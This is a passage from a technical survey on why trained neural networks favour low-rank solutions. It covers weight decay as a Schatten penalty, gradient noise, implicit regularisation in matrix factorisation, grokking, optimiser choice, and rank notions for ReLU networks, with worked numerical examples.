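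A minimum that underestimates the rank, such as the zero matrix, does not fit the observed entries. Wang and Jacot suggest avoiding such minima with a small λ, so that training first fits the data almost as if there were no penalty and only then reduces the weights. A minimum that overestimates the rank is harder to avoid, since it fits the observed entries up to an error of order λ and gets only the unobserved entries wrong.

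### Can gradient noise lower the rank?

Wang and Jacot's main theorem covers stochastic gradient descent that uses one randomly chosen observed entry per step. For each r, they define a set of weights that are bounded, nearly balanced and close to rank r or less. If λ and the learning rate η are small enough, training that enters this set never leaves it. For any r ≥ 1, training from any starting point eventually enters the set with probability 1, so the rank can fall but not rise again.

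When L ≥ 3, training can't leave the set because weight decay shrinks small singular values faster than the loss can increase them, as the equation for dx/dt above shows. This holds even with the noise of single-entry gradients.

The proof that training reaches the set relies on the chance that every entry drawn over T steps comes from the same r columns of the matrix. The weights used only for the other columns then receive no gradient from the data and decay towards zero, leaving a product of rank about r. For an m by n matrix, the probability of such a run is at least (r/min(m, n))^T, where T must be of order 1/(ηλ), up to logarithmic factors.

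Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait can be "absurdly large". For a 2 by 2 matrix with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is 50, so even without the logarithmic factors the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.001, the bound is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The argument also depends on sampling with replacement. In practice people shuffle the data and go through all of it once per epoch, so long runs from one column do not occur. With three observed entries in a 2 by 2 matrix, at most four draws in a row can come from the same column.

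Training for too long is also a problem, because training eventually enters the set for r = 1 and stays there, so the final rank is about one at most, whatever the true rank. One would have to stop at the right moment. The conclusion that training stays in this set contradicts a common approximation that treats gradient noise as Gaussian, under which training could jump from any minimum to any other and back.

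### The 2 by 2 experiments

To see jumps happen, Wang and Jacot needed a problem that gradient descent fails to solve but stochastic gradient descent can solve in reasonable time, and they found such problems hard to come by. They settled on the 2 by 2 matrix with

rows (1, x) and (ε, 1),

where x is missing. It has rank one only if x = 1/ε. For ε = 1/4 this is the completion that failed earlier, with its rows swapped.

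With three factors, a hidden width of 100 and ε = 0.25, they trained at λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, after 500 gentler steps to prevent divergence. The second singular value of the product collapsed around step 2,000. At various times they also started separate runs from the current weights, with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, to fit the data closely. Runs that started before the collapse gave a rank-two matrix with the wrong value for the missing entry, while runs that started later recovered the right value. In five other runs, with ε = 0.2, λ and η alternated between high and low values, and every jump happened while they were high.

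A jump after 2,000 steps is far too early for the lucky run of samples that the proof relies on to be a plausible cause. The large learning rate probably caused it in some more ordinary way. Because λ and η increase together in these schedules, some of the effect may also come from the stronger penalty rather than the noise.

The rank-one solution that training eventually reached doesn't have the lowest penalty either. With three factors, q = 2/3, and the rank-one completion for ε = 1/4 has a Schatten penalty of 4.25^(2/3) ≈ 2.62, while the best rank-two completion has about 1.98. So once λ is small, the rank-two solution that gradient descent finds is the better minimum of the objective, and the jump led away from it. The jump happened to help recover the missing entry, but these experiments don't show noise helping training to minimise a Schatten penalty.

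Deeper networks were more likely to jump. With ε = 0.1, Wang and Jacot trained five networks with three factors and five with four, all on the same schedule. None of the three-factor networks jumped, but all of the four-factor networks did within the first 5,000 steps. Since λ on each factor was the same in both groups, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a smaller q from that of a stronger penalty.

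### Fast fitting and slow shrinkage

In some experiments a network classifies its training data almost perfectly long before it does well on new data, a pattern known as grokking. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, propose that fitting is fast and the simplification of the singular values slow. They analyse the objective

cross-entropy + λ(σ₁^q + σ₂^q + ...), with q = 2/L,

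for the end-to-end matrix of a deep linear network.

For the fitting part, they assume that from some time on, the network's score for the correct class leads every other score by a margin that grows at a rate of at least ν. With K classes, the cross-entropy is then at most a constant times (K − 1)e^(−νt), so it falls to ε in time proportional to log(1/ε).

For the simplification, let Δ be the difference between the objective and its limiting value. Under gradient flow, Δ falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient. The assumption is that near the limit, the gradient's size is within constant factors of Δ^θ, for some θ between 1/2 and 1. Then, up to constant factors, dΔ/dt is proportional to −Δ^(2θ), and the time to reach a small value η is proportional to η^(−(2θ−1)). With θ = 3/4, reducing Δ a hundredfold takes ten times as long, whereas reducing the cross-entropy a hundredfold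 adds only a fixed 4.6/ν to the training time.

Both rates are proved only for linear models, under assumptions about late training that Tan and colleagues do not derive. These assumptions can't both hold indefinitely. If the end-to-end matrix converges, as the slow rate requires, the differences between class scores converge too, and the cross-entropy levels off above zero. The logarithmic rate can then hold for only part of training.

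It is also unclear how often θ exceeds 1/2. For squared error, Chen and colleagues describe exponential convergence, which corresponds to θ = 1/2, just outside the assumed range. Tan and colleagues analyse a flow that acts directly on the end-to-end matrix, so small singular values shrink faster and faster. But in a network that trains its factors, the decay term is proportional to x, so shrinkage slows as x gets smaller.

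Directions can grow and shrink at different speeds even without assuming a power law. With two balanced factors, the case study's objective and λ = 0.01, a direction with s = 1 grows from x = 0.1 to 0.98 in about 3.4 units of time. A more general problem may also have directions that do not affect the training loss. For these, g = 0 and x shrinks only like e^(−0.02t), so going from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 230 units, nearly seventy times as long.

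Tan and colleagues' results for nonlinear networks are conditional. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the units active on each training example stay the same for some period, the network computes a linear function plus a constant on each example during that period. Their linear analysis can then apply, provided that its other assumptions hold. They do not prove that the set of active units ever stops changing. In their experiments, ReLU networks learned addition modulo 113 with weight decay between 0.6 and 1.0. The stable rank fell late in training, which is consistent with their account, but they treat this only as qualitative support.

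## Does gradient descent without a penalty minimise a Schatten norm?

Factorised models often learn a low-rank product even when λ = 0. Every matrix that fits the data then has zero loss, so the preference for low rank has to come from the path that training takes. In some special cases, but not in general, this path ends at the fit that a tiny amount of weight decay would lead to, which has the lowest nuclear norm for two factors and the lowest Schatten-2/L penalty for L factors.

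### The nuclear norm conjecture

*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) starts with gradient descent on a single matrix X. Starting from X = 0, gradient descent converges to the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices, so X is too, and the only fit of that form is the one with the smallest norm.

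They then write X = UUᵀ, where U is square, so the rank of X is not limited. This makes X positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Gradient flow starts at αX₀, for some full-rank X₀, and they consider the limit of its endpoint as α shrinks to zero. They conjecture that if this limit exists and fits the data, it has the lowest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data.

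For example, suppose X is 2 by 2 and the only measurement is 2X₁₁ + X₂₂ = 2. Gradient descent on X itself ends at X₁₁ = 0.8 and X₂₂ = 0.4, which has rank two. Gradient flow on U from X = αI keeps X diagonal, with X₂₂ = √(αX₁₁). For α = 10⁻⁶ it ends at about X₁₁ = 0.9995 and X₂₂ = 0.001, close to the minimum nuclear norm fit of X₁₁ = 1 and X₂₂ = 0.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when the measurement matrices commute (the order of multiplication doesn't matter) and X₀ is the identity. For other measurements they relied on experiments, including a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems with 3 by 3 matrices. For small α, most solutions had a nuclear norm close to the minimum. On a set of 100,000 film ratings, the factorised solution had a nuclear norm of 8,876. The minimum was 8,391, and gradient descent on X gave 20,912. They also noticed gaps in some other experiments, and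 said these might mean that only a weaker conjecture holds.

### More than two factors

Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the guess that gradient descent on L factors minimises the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm. They proved that, when the measurements commute and the starting point is a tiny multiple of the identity, gradient descent on three or more factors minimises the nuclear norm, as it does with two. This counts against the guess, since the nuclear norm and the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm can have different minimisers.

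Suppose the data fix only the diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix, both at 1. If training starts from a multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero, so it ends at the identity at any depth. The identity has the lowest nuclear norm of any matrix that fits the data. But with three factors, the all-ones matrix has a lower Schatten penalty, as in the earlier example with the same data.

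The nuclear norm does not explain the paper's matrix completion experiments either. These fitted products of two, three or four matrices to random subsets of the entries of low-rank 100 by 100 matrices. With plenty of entries, both gradient descent and nuclear norm minimisation recover the true matrix, so those results don't show whether gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm. With fewer entries, gradient descent found matrices with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum but a lower effective rank, and they were closer to the true matrix. Products of three or four matrices did better than products of two.

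Arora and colleagues proposed looking at the training path instead. For balanced factors under gradient flow, they prove that each singular value σ of the product follows

dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) g,

where g = uᵀGv is again the rate at which the loss would fall if σ increased. This is the earlier equation for L factors with λ = 0, but it also holds while the singular vectors are turning.

A large singular value therefore grows faster than a small one with the same g. Suppose two singular values start at 0.002 and 0.001 and always have equal g. The table gives the smaller one's value when the larger reaches 1.

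| L | Exponent | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 0.0095 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.002 |

With one matrix, both singular values gain the same amount. With two factors, their ratio stays the same, and with three or more, it grows. In real training, the values of g differ and change as the singular vectors turn. *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) points out that the general claim that the gap widens with depth is not fully formal, because it assumes that the singular vectors have already settled.

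### A problem in which every norm grows

Could some other norm explain the results? Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, rule this out with a 2 by 2 matrix in which x is missing:

rows (x, 1) and (1, 0).

Its determinant is −1 for every x, so its singular values are σ₁ and 1/σ₁, where σ₁ = (|x| + √(x² + 4))/2. For every q > 0, the Schatten-q penalty σ₁^q + σ₁^(−q) is smallest at x = 0, where σ₁ = 1. Any other norm or quasi-norm also grows without limit as |x| does, so its minimiser has a bounded x. The effective rank, by contrast, falls as |x| grows, from 2 at x = 0 to about 1.06 at x = 10 and 1.001 at x = 100, although no value of x gives rank one.

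Gradient flow on two or more balanced factors takes the second route if the product starts with a positive determinant. The exponent in the growth equation is at least 1 for L ≥ 2, so a positive singular value can't reach zero in finite time and the determinant can't change sign. This means that w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁ throughout training, where w₁₁, w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂ are the entries of the product. As the product fits the data, w₁₂w₂₁ approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so |w₁₁| has to go to infinity. Once all three observed entries are within 0.01 of their targets, |w₁₁| is above 98.

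With the usual random initialisations, the determinant is positive half the time, however small the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover the other half. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two factors whose product starts at a multiple of the identity, and they rely on experiments for greater depths. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, also report that the preference for low rank persists in experiments where the factors grow without bound.

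Gradient descent can fail to minimise the nuclear norm even when fitting the data doesn't force x to infinity. Replacing the observed 0 with 1/4 gives the completion problem that nuclear norm minimisation got wrong earlier, with its rows and columns reversed. The determinant is then x/4 − 1. If training starts with a positive determinant and fits the data, x must end up at 4 or more, so the nuclear norm is at least 4.25, while the minimum is 2.

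### Rank that rises one step at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the path itself. They show that under certain conditions, gradient flow on W = UUᵀ from very small weights follows the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start at W = 0 and find the top eigenvector of G, minus the gradient of the loss.
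2. Add a tiny component in that direction and train with the rank limited to one until progress stops.
3. If G still has a positive eigenvalue, add a tiny component along its new top eigenvector, raise the rank limit by one and train again. Otherwise stop.

These steps arise from the dynamics of gradient flow. Near W = 0, the component along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ grows like e^(2μt), so the component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others while all of them are still tiny. Training then slows near the best rank-one matrix. If that matrix doesn't minimise the loss, it is a saddle point, and the same process repeats from there.

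The process is easiest to follow when the target is fully known. With the loss ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖² and a start at αI, the direction with target value s stays near zero until about t = log(1/α)/(2s) and then rises quickly to s. For α = 10⁻⁶ and target values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the directions rise at about t = 2.3, 5.8, 9.9 and 17.3. At t = 4 the matrix is nearly rank one, but by t = 25 all four singular values have reached full size. Weight decay would have removed the small ones permanently. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) treats early stopping as a way to get a low-rank approximation whose rank depends on the stopping time.

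When a low-rank matrix fits the data exactly, no such timing is needed. Li and colleagues prove that if the first phase ends at a rank-one minimiser of the loss, gradient flow ends there too as the initial weights shrink to zero. The conditions are that:

- the loss is convex in W and analytic (it has a convergent power series around each point);
- the largest eigenvalue of G at W = 0 is positive and strictly larger than the second;
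- the starting matrix has a component along the top eigenvector that doesn't vanish relative to its size;
- the rank-one path stays bounded.

The later phases need similar conditions at each saddle, which Li and colleagues expect to hold generically but don't prove. In experiments with random 4 by 4 starts, *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) found that the loss fell in steps as the rank rose, as predicted.

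The theorem also refutes the nuclear norm conjecture as Gunasekar and colleagues stated it, which assumes that gradient flow converges to a finite limit. For example, suppose a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix has 1 in entry (1,3), 100 in entries (1,4) and (2,3), the same values in their mirror images, and all other entries missing. Gradient flow from tiny weights converges to vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), which has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002, although a rank-two matrix fits the known entries with a nuclear norm of 400.

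Depth matters because real initial weights are not infinitesimal. When a rank-one matrix fits, Li and colleagues estimate that training with two factors leaves the other singular values at order α^(1−μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of G at the start. If μ₂ is 90% of μ₁, these singular values are about 0.25 even when α = 10⁻⁶. For three or more factors initialised at a multiple of the identity, they prove that training comes within order α of the rank-one solution. Using more than three factors improves this rate very little.

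### Ties and starting points

If the data consist of two diagonal entries equal to 1, the top eigenvalues of G are tied and the greedy theorem doesn't apply. Shin and Yun solve this case for factors that all start with α on the diagonal and α/m off it. For m = 10, the product of two factors ends with singular values of 1.20 and 0.80, however small α is. With three factors, they are 1.96 and 0.045 for α = 0.1, and 2.00 and 0.0001 for α = 0.01. Both singular values have the same g here, so this is the same widening gap as in the table, but in a problem where the singular vectors provably don't change. Shin and Yun also prove that with three or more factors the stable rank tends to one as α shrinks, including for larger matrices and for blocks of equal observed entries.

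With three factors, gradient descent in this example converges to the all-ones matrix, as the Schatten-2/L guess predicts. But when the same network starts from an exact multiple of the identity, it converges to the identity. The data and architecture are the same in both cases, so no penalty on the end-to-end matrix alone can explain both results.

Earlier training can matter in the same way. Suppose two factors start at a multiple of the identity and are trained to fit the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, and then training resumes with the upper-right entry revealed as 0.5. The rank-one completion has 2 in the remaining corner, and the minimum nuclear norm completion has 0.5. Shin and Yun prove that gradient flow puts a negative number in that corner. With weight decay on the two factors, the starting point would matter much less, because every local minimum is then global.

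### The choice of optimiser

The theory above is about gradient descent, but most large networks are trained with Adam. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared how well nine optimisers recovered a hidden 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 as a product of two factors, with no penalty and enough random measurements to make recovery possible. Gradient descent and three others reached a relative error below 0.3 at some learning rate. Adam and four other optimisers that treat entries separately never did, and Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates.

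Singh's explanation starts from a symmetry in which rotating both factors, from (U, V) to (UQ, VQ) with Q orthogonal, leaves UVᵀ unchanged. Gradient descent from the rotated factors produces the same products at every step, but Adam doesn't, because it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's own running scale. Moving gradually from separate scales to one shared scale lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.201. But preserving the symmetry isn't sufficient for a low error, since one optimiser that does so reached 0.61, worse than Adam.

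*Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (2023), however, trained factorisations of rank-5 matrices of size 100 by 100 and found that Adam recovered the rank almost exactly once there were more than two factors. Singh's result is therefore best read as a warning about two-factor models, such as LoRA.

### When the Schatten penalty comes back

Training with cross-entropy can implicitly impose a Schatten penalty even without weight decay. If a deep linear network can classify all its training data correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing. Their direction tends towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping every example's margin at least 1. By the factorisation identity, this amounts to a Schatten-2/L penalty on the product of the layers, although the stationary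 point need not be the global minimum. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) explains the mechanism in terms of low-rank matrices losing less norm when multiplied. For example, four layers of Frobenius norm 1, with matching singular vectors and equal nonzero singular values, give a product of norm 0.35 at rank 2 and 0.037 at rank 9. In the paper's experiments with ten classes, the effective rank of the matrix of class scores fell as depth increased.

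With squared error, the Schatten account is exact only for the minimum of an objective with explicit weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes how, when the weight decay λ is small, training first follows the unpenalised path to a fit, then moves along the set of fits in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights. In matrix sensing, this second phase usually lowers the rank. But in Razin and Cohen's problem, a small weight decay puts the minimum near x = 0, where the two singular values are equal, while unpenalised training can bring the effective rank close to one.

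## How much of this holds for networks with nonlinear activations?

A nonlinear network has no end-to-end matrix for a Schatten penalty to act on. If only one layer is nonlinear, weight decay is still exactly equivalent to a Schatten penalty on one matrix inside the network. If every hidden layer is nonlinear, most known results describe the function that a very deep network computes at the global minimum, and training may not reach that minimum.

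### One ReLU layer after several linear layers

Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, study networks of the form

f(x) = aᵀ[W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁x + b]₊ + c,

where [·]₊ is the ReLU, a holds the output weights, and b and c are biases. The linear layers don't let the network express any new functions, because their product is a single matrix W. They only change the cost of each function, which is

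(1/L)(‖a‖² + ‖W₁‖² + ... + ‖W_{L−1}‖²).

The ReLU units receive only Wx + b, so for a given W we can choose the factors that minimise their squared norms. By the identity for products of matrices, which Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, also prove, the cost becomes

(1/L)‖a‖² + ((L−1)/L)(σ₁^q + σ₂^q + ...), with q = 2/(L−1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W. Training the deep network with weight decay therefore has the same minimum as training a two-layer network with a Schatten-q penalty on its inner weights. Two linear layers before the ReLU give the nuclear norm, and three give q = 2/3.

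Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving its output weight leaves f unchanged but alters both terms of this formula, so finding the minimum penalty for f also requires minimising over such rescalings. Ongie and Willett do this for two special cases in which every row of W has length 1. If all the rows are parallel, the minimum penalty is (|a₁| + |a₂| + ...)^(2/L). If they are perpendicular, it is |a₁|^(2/L) + |a₂|^(2/L) + ... For two units with output weights of 1, both formulas give 2 in a two-layer network. With four layers, the minimum penalty is 1.41 if the rows are parallel and 2 if they are perpendicular.

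An example from Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, has three training points in the plane. The function must be 0 at the origin and 1 at the points (cos φ, sin φ) and (−cos φ, sin φ). For φ below 30°, the cheapest two-layer fit has one ReLU unit pointing at each of the last two points. The function |x₁|/cos φ also fits, and it depends on only one input direction. For φ = 20° the costs are:

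| Layers | One unit pointing at each point | One input direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 1.65 |

One extra linear layer is enough to reverse the order.

Linear layers don't always align the units, though. Ongie and Willett also fit points that lie on two rays. When the rays are 0.55π apart, the three-layer fit with the lowest penalty has aligned units. When they are 0.52π apart, the fit that minimises the two-layer penalty has a lower three-layer penalty than the aligned fit. If the input is a single number, adding linear layers doesn't change which fit has the lowest penalty, because the L-layer penalty is the two-layer penalty raised to the power 2/L.

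### Functions that depend on few input directions

Parkinson and colleagues measure how many input directions a scalar function f depends on. They average the matrix ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over random inputs x and call the rank r of the averaged matrix the index rank of f. A direction along which f doesn't change adds nothing to this rank. The square roots s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ ... of the averaged matrix's eigenvalues measure how strongly f varies along the corresponding eigenvectors.

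Writing R_L(f) for the L-layer cost, they prove that

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + ... ≤ R_L(f) ≤ r^(1−2/L) R₂(f)^(2/L).

Both ends tend to r as L grows, so with enough linear layers the cost approaches the number of input directions that f uses.

The same inequalities limit the number of directions used by the cheapest fit to a dataset. Let m be the number of its sᵢ above some tolerance ε. Its cost is at least mε^(2/L), and no more than the cost of any other function g that fits the data. If g has index rank r, then

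m ≤ r × (R₂(g)/(εr))^(2/L).

Adding too many linear layers can make the fit with the lowest penalty use too few directions. Parkinson and colleagues take 32 samples of [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, which has index rank 2. Its two units are perpendicular, so its penalty is 2 at any depth. The lowest-penalty fit of index rank 1 that they found is a very jagged function with a two-layer penalty of about 287.5. With L layers, its penalty is at most 287.5^(2/L), which is below 2 from 17 layers on, so the jagged function then has a lower penalty than the true one.

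The bound on m needs more layers to become useful. The inputs here are two-dimensional, so m is at most 2 at any depth. With ε = 0.001 and the jagged function as g, the bound first forces m down to 1 at 37 layers.

Parkinson and colleagues trained networks of up to nine layers on functions of 20 inputs with index rank 1, 2 or 5, choosing the depth and weight decay on separate validation data. The weaker singular values sᵢ were often orders of magnitude smaller than in networks without extra linear layers. No network used fewer directions than the true function, though many used more. With a little label noise and a well-chosen depth, the number was almost always exactly right.

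Replacing the extra linear layers with ReLU layers removed the effect. On data that depended on a single input direction, deeper ReLU networks did not learn functions concentrated on fewer directions than shallower ones did.

### A notion of rank for nonlinear functions

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, considers fully connected networks with a ReLU or similar activation after every hidden layer. Let R(f; L) be the smallest sum of squared weights and biases with which L layers can express f on a bounded set of inputs. For a linear function, R(f; L)/L tends to the rank of its matrix as L grows. Jacot proves that for a piecewise linear function it tends to a number between two generalisations of rank:

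- The Jacobian rank is the highest rank, over all inputs x, of the matrix of derivatives of f at x.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f is a composition h∘g, where g maps the input to k numbers, h maps those to the output, and both are continuous and piecewise linear.

To see the upper bound, suppose f = h∘g, where g outputs k numbers. A deep network can compute g in its first few layers, copy the k numbers through the layers in between, and compute h in its last few. A copying layer needs k weights of 1, so it adds k to the penalty. The layers that compute g and h add a fixed amount, which becomes negligible after dividing by L.

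The lower bound uses the Schatten penalty again. Near almost any input, a ReLU network is linear and its derivative matrix is

W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁W₁,

where each D is diagonal, with ones for active units and zeros for the rest. Multiplying by D can't increase a Frobenius norm. The inequality for products of L matrices then shows that the Schatten-2/L penalty of the derivative matrix is at most R(f; L)/L, and as L grows this penalty tends to the matrix's rank.

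Jacot conjectures that the limit is always the bottleneck rank. The two ranks agree for any function that is a linear map with an invertible piecewise linear function before and after it, but they can differ. For example, take a point (x₀, x₁) in the plane and shrink the coordinate of larger magnitude until both have the same magnitude. This maps the plane onto an X shape and leaves the points of the X fixed. The derivative matrix has rank 1 wherever it exists. But the bottleneck rank is 2, because no continuous function can map an X to a line without sending two of its points to the same place. (Jacot's printed formula for this example has its two cases swapped, which makes the function jump at the axes.)

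Under either definition, every non-constant function with a single output has rank 1, whether it uses one input or all twenty. Extra ReLU layers therefore don't push such a function towards fewer input directions the way extra linear layers do.

The costs of nonlinear networks also behave somewhat like Schatten quasi-norms at finite depth. Ongie and Parhi prove that for deep ReLU networks with L layers, the cost raised to the power L/2 satisfies a weakened triangle inequality. The set of functions with cost at most 1 is not convex when the network has more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs.

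### Choosing the depth

In matrix completion, the goal is usually to find the lowest rank that fits the data. For nonlinear functions that rank is too low, because a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set with distinct inputs. It projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then maps each point to its target. Jacot concludes that at a global minimum of a deep enough network, R(f; L)/L is at most 1 + C_N/L, where C_N depends on the N training examples. The second singular value of the derivative matrix is then exponentially small in L.

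The penalty on this solution grows with the amount of data. If the true function has k-dimensional outputs, a rank-one function has to trace a curve through N points scattered over k dimensions. The length of that curve grows like N^(1−1/k), so the function needs steep slopes and therefore large weights. The penalty on the true function is at most kL + C, where C does not depend on N. So there should be a range of depths in which a network with weight decay recovers the true rank.

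In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot estimates that the steep slopes add at least about 2(1 − 1/k) log N to the penalty for a rank-one fit. Setting L + 2(1 − 1/k) log N equal to kL gives L = (2/k) log N, plus omitted constants. If the estimate has the right growth rate, a thousand times more data raises the upper end of the range by only about seven layers for k = 2.

In 2022, Jacot trained a 13-layer network of width 100 on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The hidden representations in the middle layers had about four large singular values, and the ReLUs there changed almost nothing, as expected of layers that copy their input. The sum of squared weights divided by the depth L ended near 6.

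In the follow-up, Jacot trained networks of many depths on data with a true rank of 2. The rank of the middle weight matrix fell in steps as the depth increased, and beyond 25 layers all the weights went to zero. Networks often overestimated the true rank, but none underestimated it while still fitting the data, although in theory the global minimum of a deep enough network does. Jacot also proves that, as the depth L grows, almost every weight matrix of a minimum-norm network has as many singular values close to 1 as the limiting rank, while the rest shrink at least as fast as 1/√L.

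### When do the individual layers have low rank?

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, prove a result about the weight matrices that doesn't need infinite depth. Suppose a ReLU network with k layers and a single non-negative output fits the data, and each layer has a Frobenius norm of at most B. Suppose also that some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1. Now take the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights among networks with K > k layers that are at least as wide. The average over its layers of

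spectral norm / Frobenius norm

is at least B^(−k/K), which tends to 1 as K grows. The ratio equals 1 only for a rank-one matrix, and its inverse square is the stable rank.

The proof first extends the k-layer network with K − k layers of one unit each and rescales it so that every layer has a norm of at most B^(k/K). The minimum-norm network has layers of equal norm, so that norm is also at most B^(k/K). Some input of length at most 1 produces an output of at least 1, so the product of the spectral norms, and hence their average, is at least 1. Dividing this average by the layers' common norm gives the bound.

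For example, suppose three layers of norm 5 fit the data. If all the layers of the minimum-norm network have the same stable rank, it is at most 2.6 with 10 layers and 1.4 with 30. The bound applies to an average over the layers, so a few layers can still have a high rank.

For two-class classification with a logistic loss, the corresponding limit for the stable rank is about 2, because the proof uses two ReLU units per layer to pass on positive and negative values. However, the theorem needs a global minimum of the minimum-norm problem, and gradient flow without a penalty is only known to approach a stationary point.

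In shallow networks, however, gradient flow can fail to find the lowest-rank fit. Timor and colleagues study a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden units, two unit-length inputs between 90° and 180° apart, and two linearly independent targets. There is always a fit in which the first weight matrix W has rank one, with the two hidden units having opposite weight vectors and each active on one input. But if gradient flow starts from small weights and reaches zero loss, W always has rank two. Once a unit is active on only one input, its weight vector can only move parallel to that input, so the two weight vectors never end up exactly opposite.

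They also ran this experiment 288 times with inputs about 90.6° apart and perpendicular targets. The loss became negligible in 79 runs, and neither matrix had a stable rank close to 1 in any of those runs.

Weight decay would not have helped, because the minimum-norm two-layer ReLU network that fits these data has a first weight matrix W of rank two. In that network, each hidden unit's weight vector points toward its own input, and ½(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²) = 2, where V is the second weight matrix. The smallest value for a fit with a rank-one W is 2.81.

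### Small batches and weight decay

*SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (Galanti et al., 2022) studies rank without using Schatten norms. It analyses stochastic gradient descent on networks that can include fully connected, convolutional, residual and attention layers. The main idea is that the gradient from a small batch has low rank.

In a fully connected layer, one example contributes an error signal times the layer's input, δhᵀ, which is a rank-one matrix. A batch of B examples therefore gives a gradient G of rank at most B. With learning rate γ and a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖², one step is

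W ← (1 − γλ)W − γG.

After T steps, W is (1 − γλ)^T times its old value plus a matrix of rank at most BT. If the norm of W has stopped changing, the old part makes up a fraction of about e^(−γλT). Setting this equal to ε gives T = log(1/ε)/(γλ), so W is within a relative error ε of a matrix with

rank ≤ B log(1/ε)/(γλ).

The bound is lower with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. It holds for any loss and does not assume that training reaches a minimum.

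With typical values, though, the bound is larger than the width of the network, so it doesn't restrict the rank. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained one network of width 256 with B = 128, γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.005. For ε = 0.1, the bound on the rank is about 590,000. They also used momentum, which acts roughly like a tenfold higher learning rate and would lower the bound to about 59,000, still 230 times the width. Even with a batch size of one, weight decay would have to shrink the weights by about 1% at every step to bring the bound below 256. In convolutional and attention layers, each example contributes one rank-one term per position, so the bound is higher still.

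A different argument gives a tighter limit on rank when training has converged. At a stationary point of the full objective, λW equals minus the gradient of the unpenalised loss. That gradient is a sum of terms δhᵀ over the training examples, so the rank of W is at most the rank of the matrix of inputs h to that layer. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, use a related fact to rewrite the weight decay penalty entirely in terms of the hidden representations. Any part of W that maps every training activation to zero adds to the penalty without affecting the training outputs, so it vanishes at a minimum. Weight matrices are therefore low-rank if the representations they act on are, and the remaining question is whether those representations are low-rank.

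### Does weight decay favour neural collapse?

Trained classifiers tend to have low-rank representations near the output. In neural collapse, the last-layer features of all training examples in a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. Deep neural collapse is the same pattern in earlier layers. With K classes, the collapsed features have rank K or K − 1, usually far below the layer's width. Weight decay favours an even lower rank, so it does not fully explain this pattern.

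Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, analyse the deep unconstrained features model, which treats the features entering the last several layers as free parameters with their own squared penalty and ignores the layers that produce them. Earlier work had proved that deep neural collapse is optimal in this model for two classes. Súkeník and colleagues show that it stops being optimal beyond two layers or two classes, because lower-rank solutions have a smaller penalty.

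A construction with ten classes shows how this can happen. Collapse with perpendicular class features needs ten singular values in every weight matrix. Instead, place the ten class features at equal spacing on a circle, which takes two coordinates, and add a third, constant coordinate. Shifting the circle makes all the coordinates non-negative, so they pass through ReLU layers unchanged. Near the output, a ReLU unit for each class computes

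cos(angle between the feature and that class) − cos 36°,

which is positive only for that class. A final matrix rescales the results to the desired outputs.

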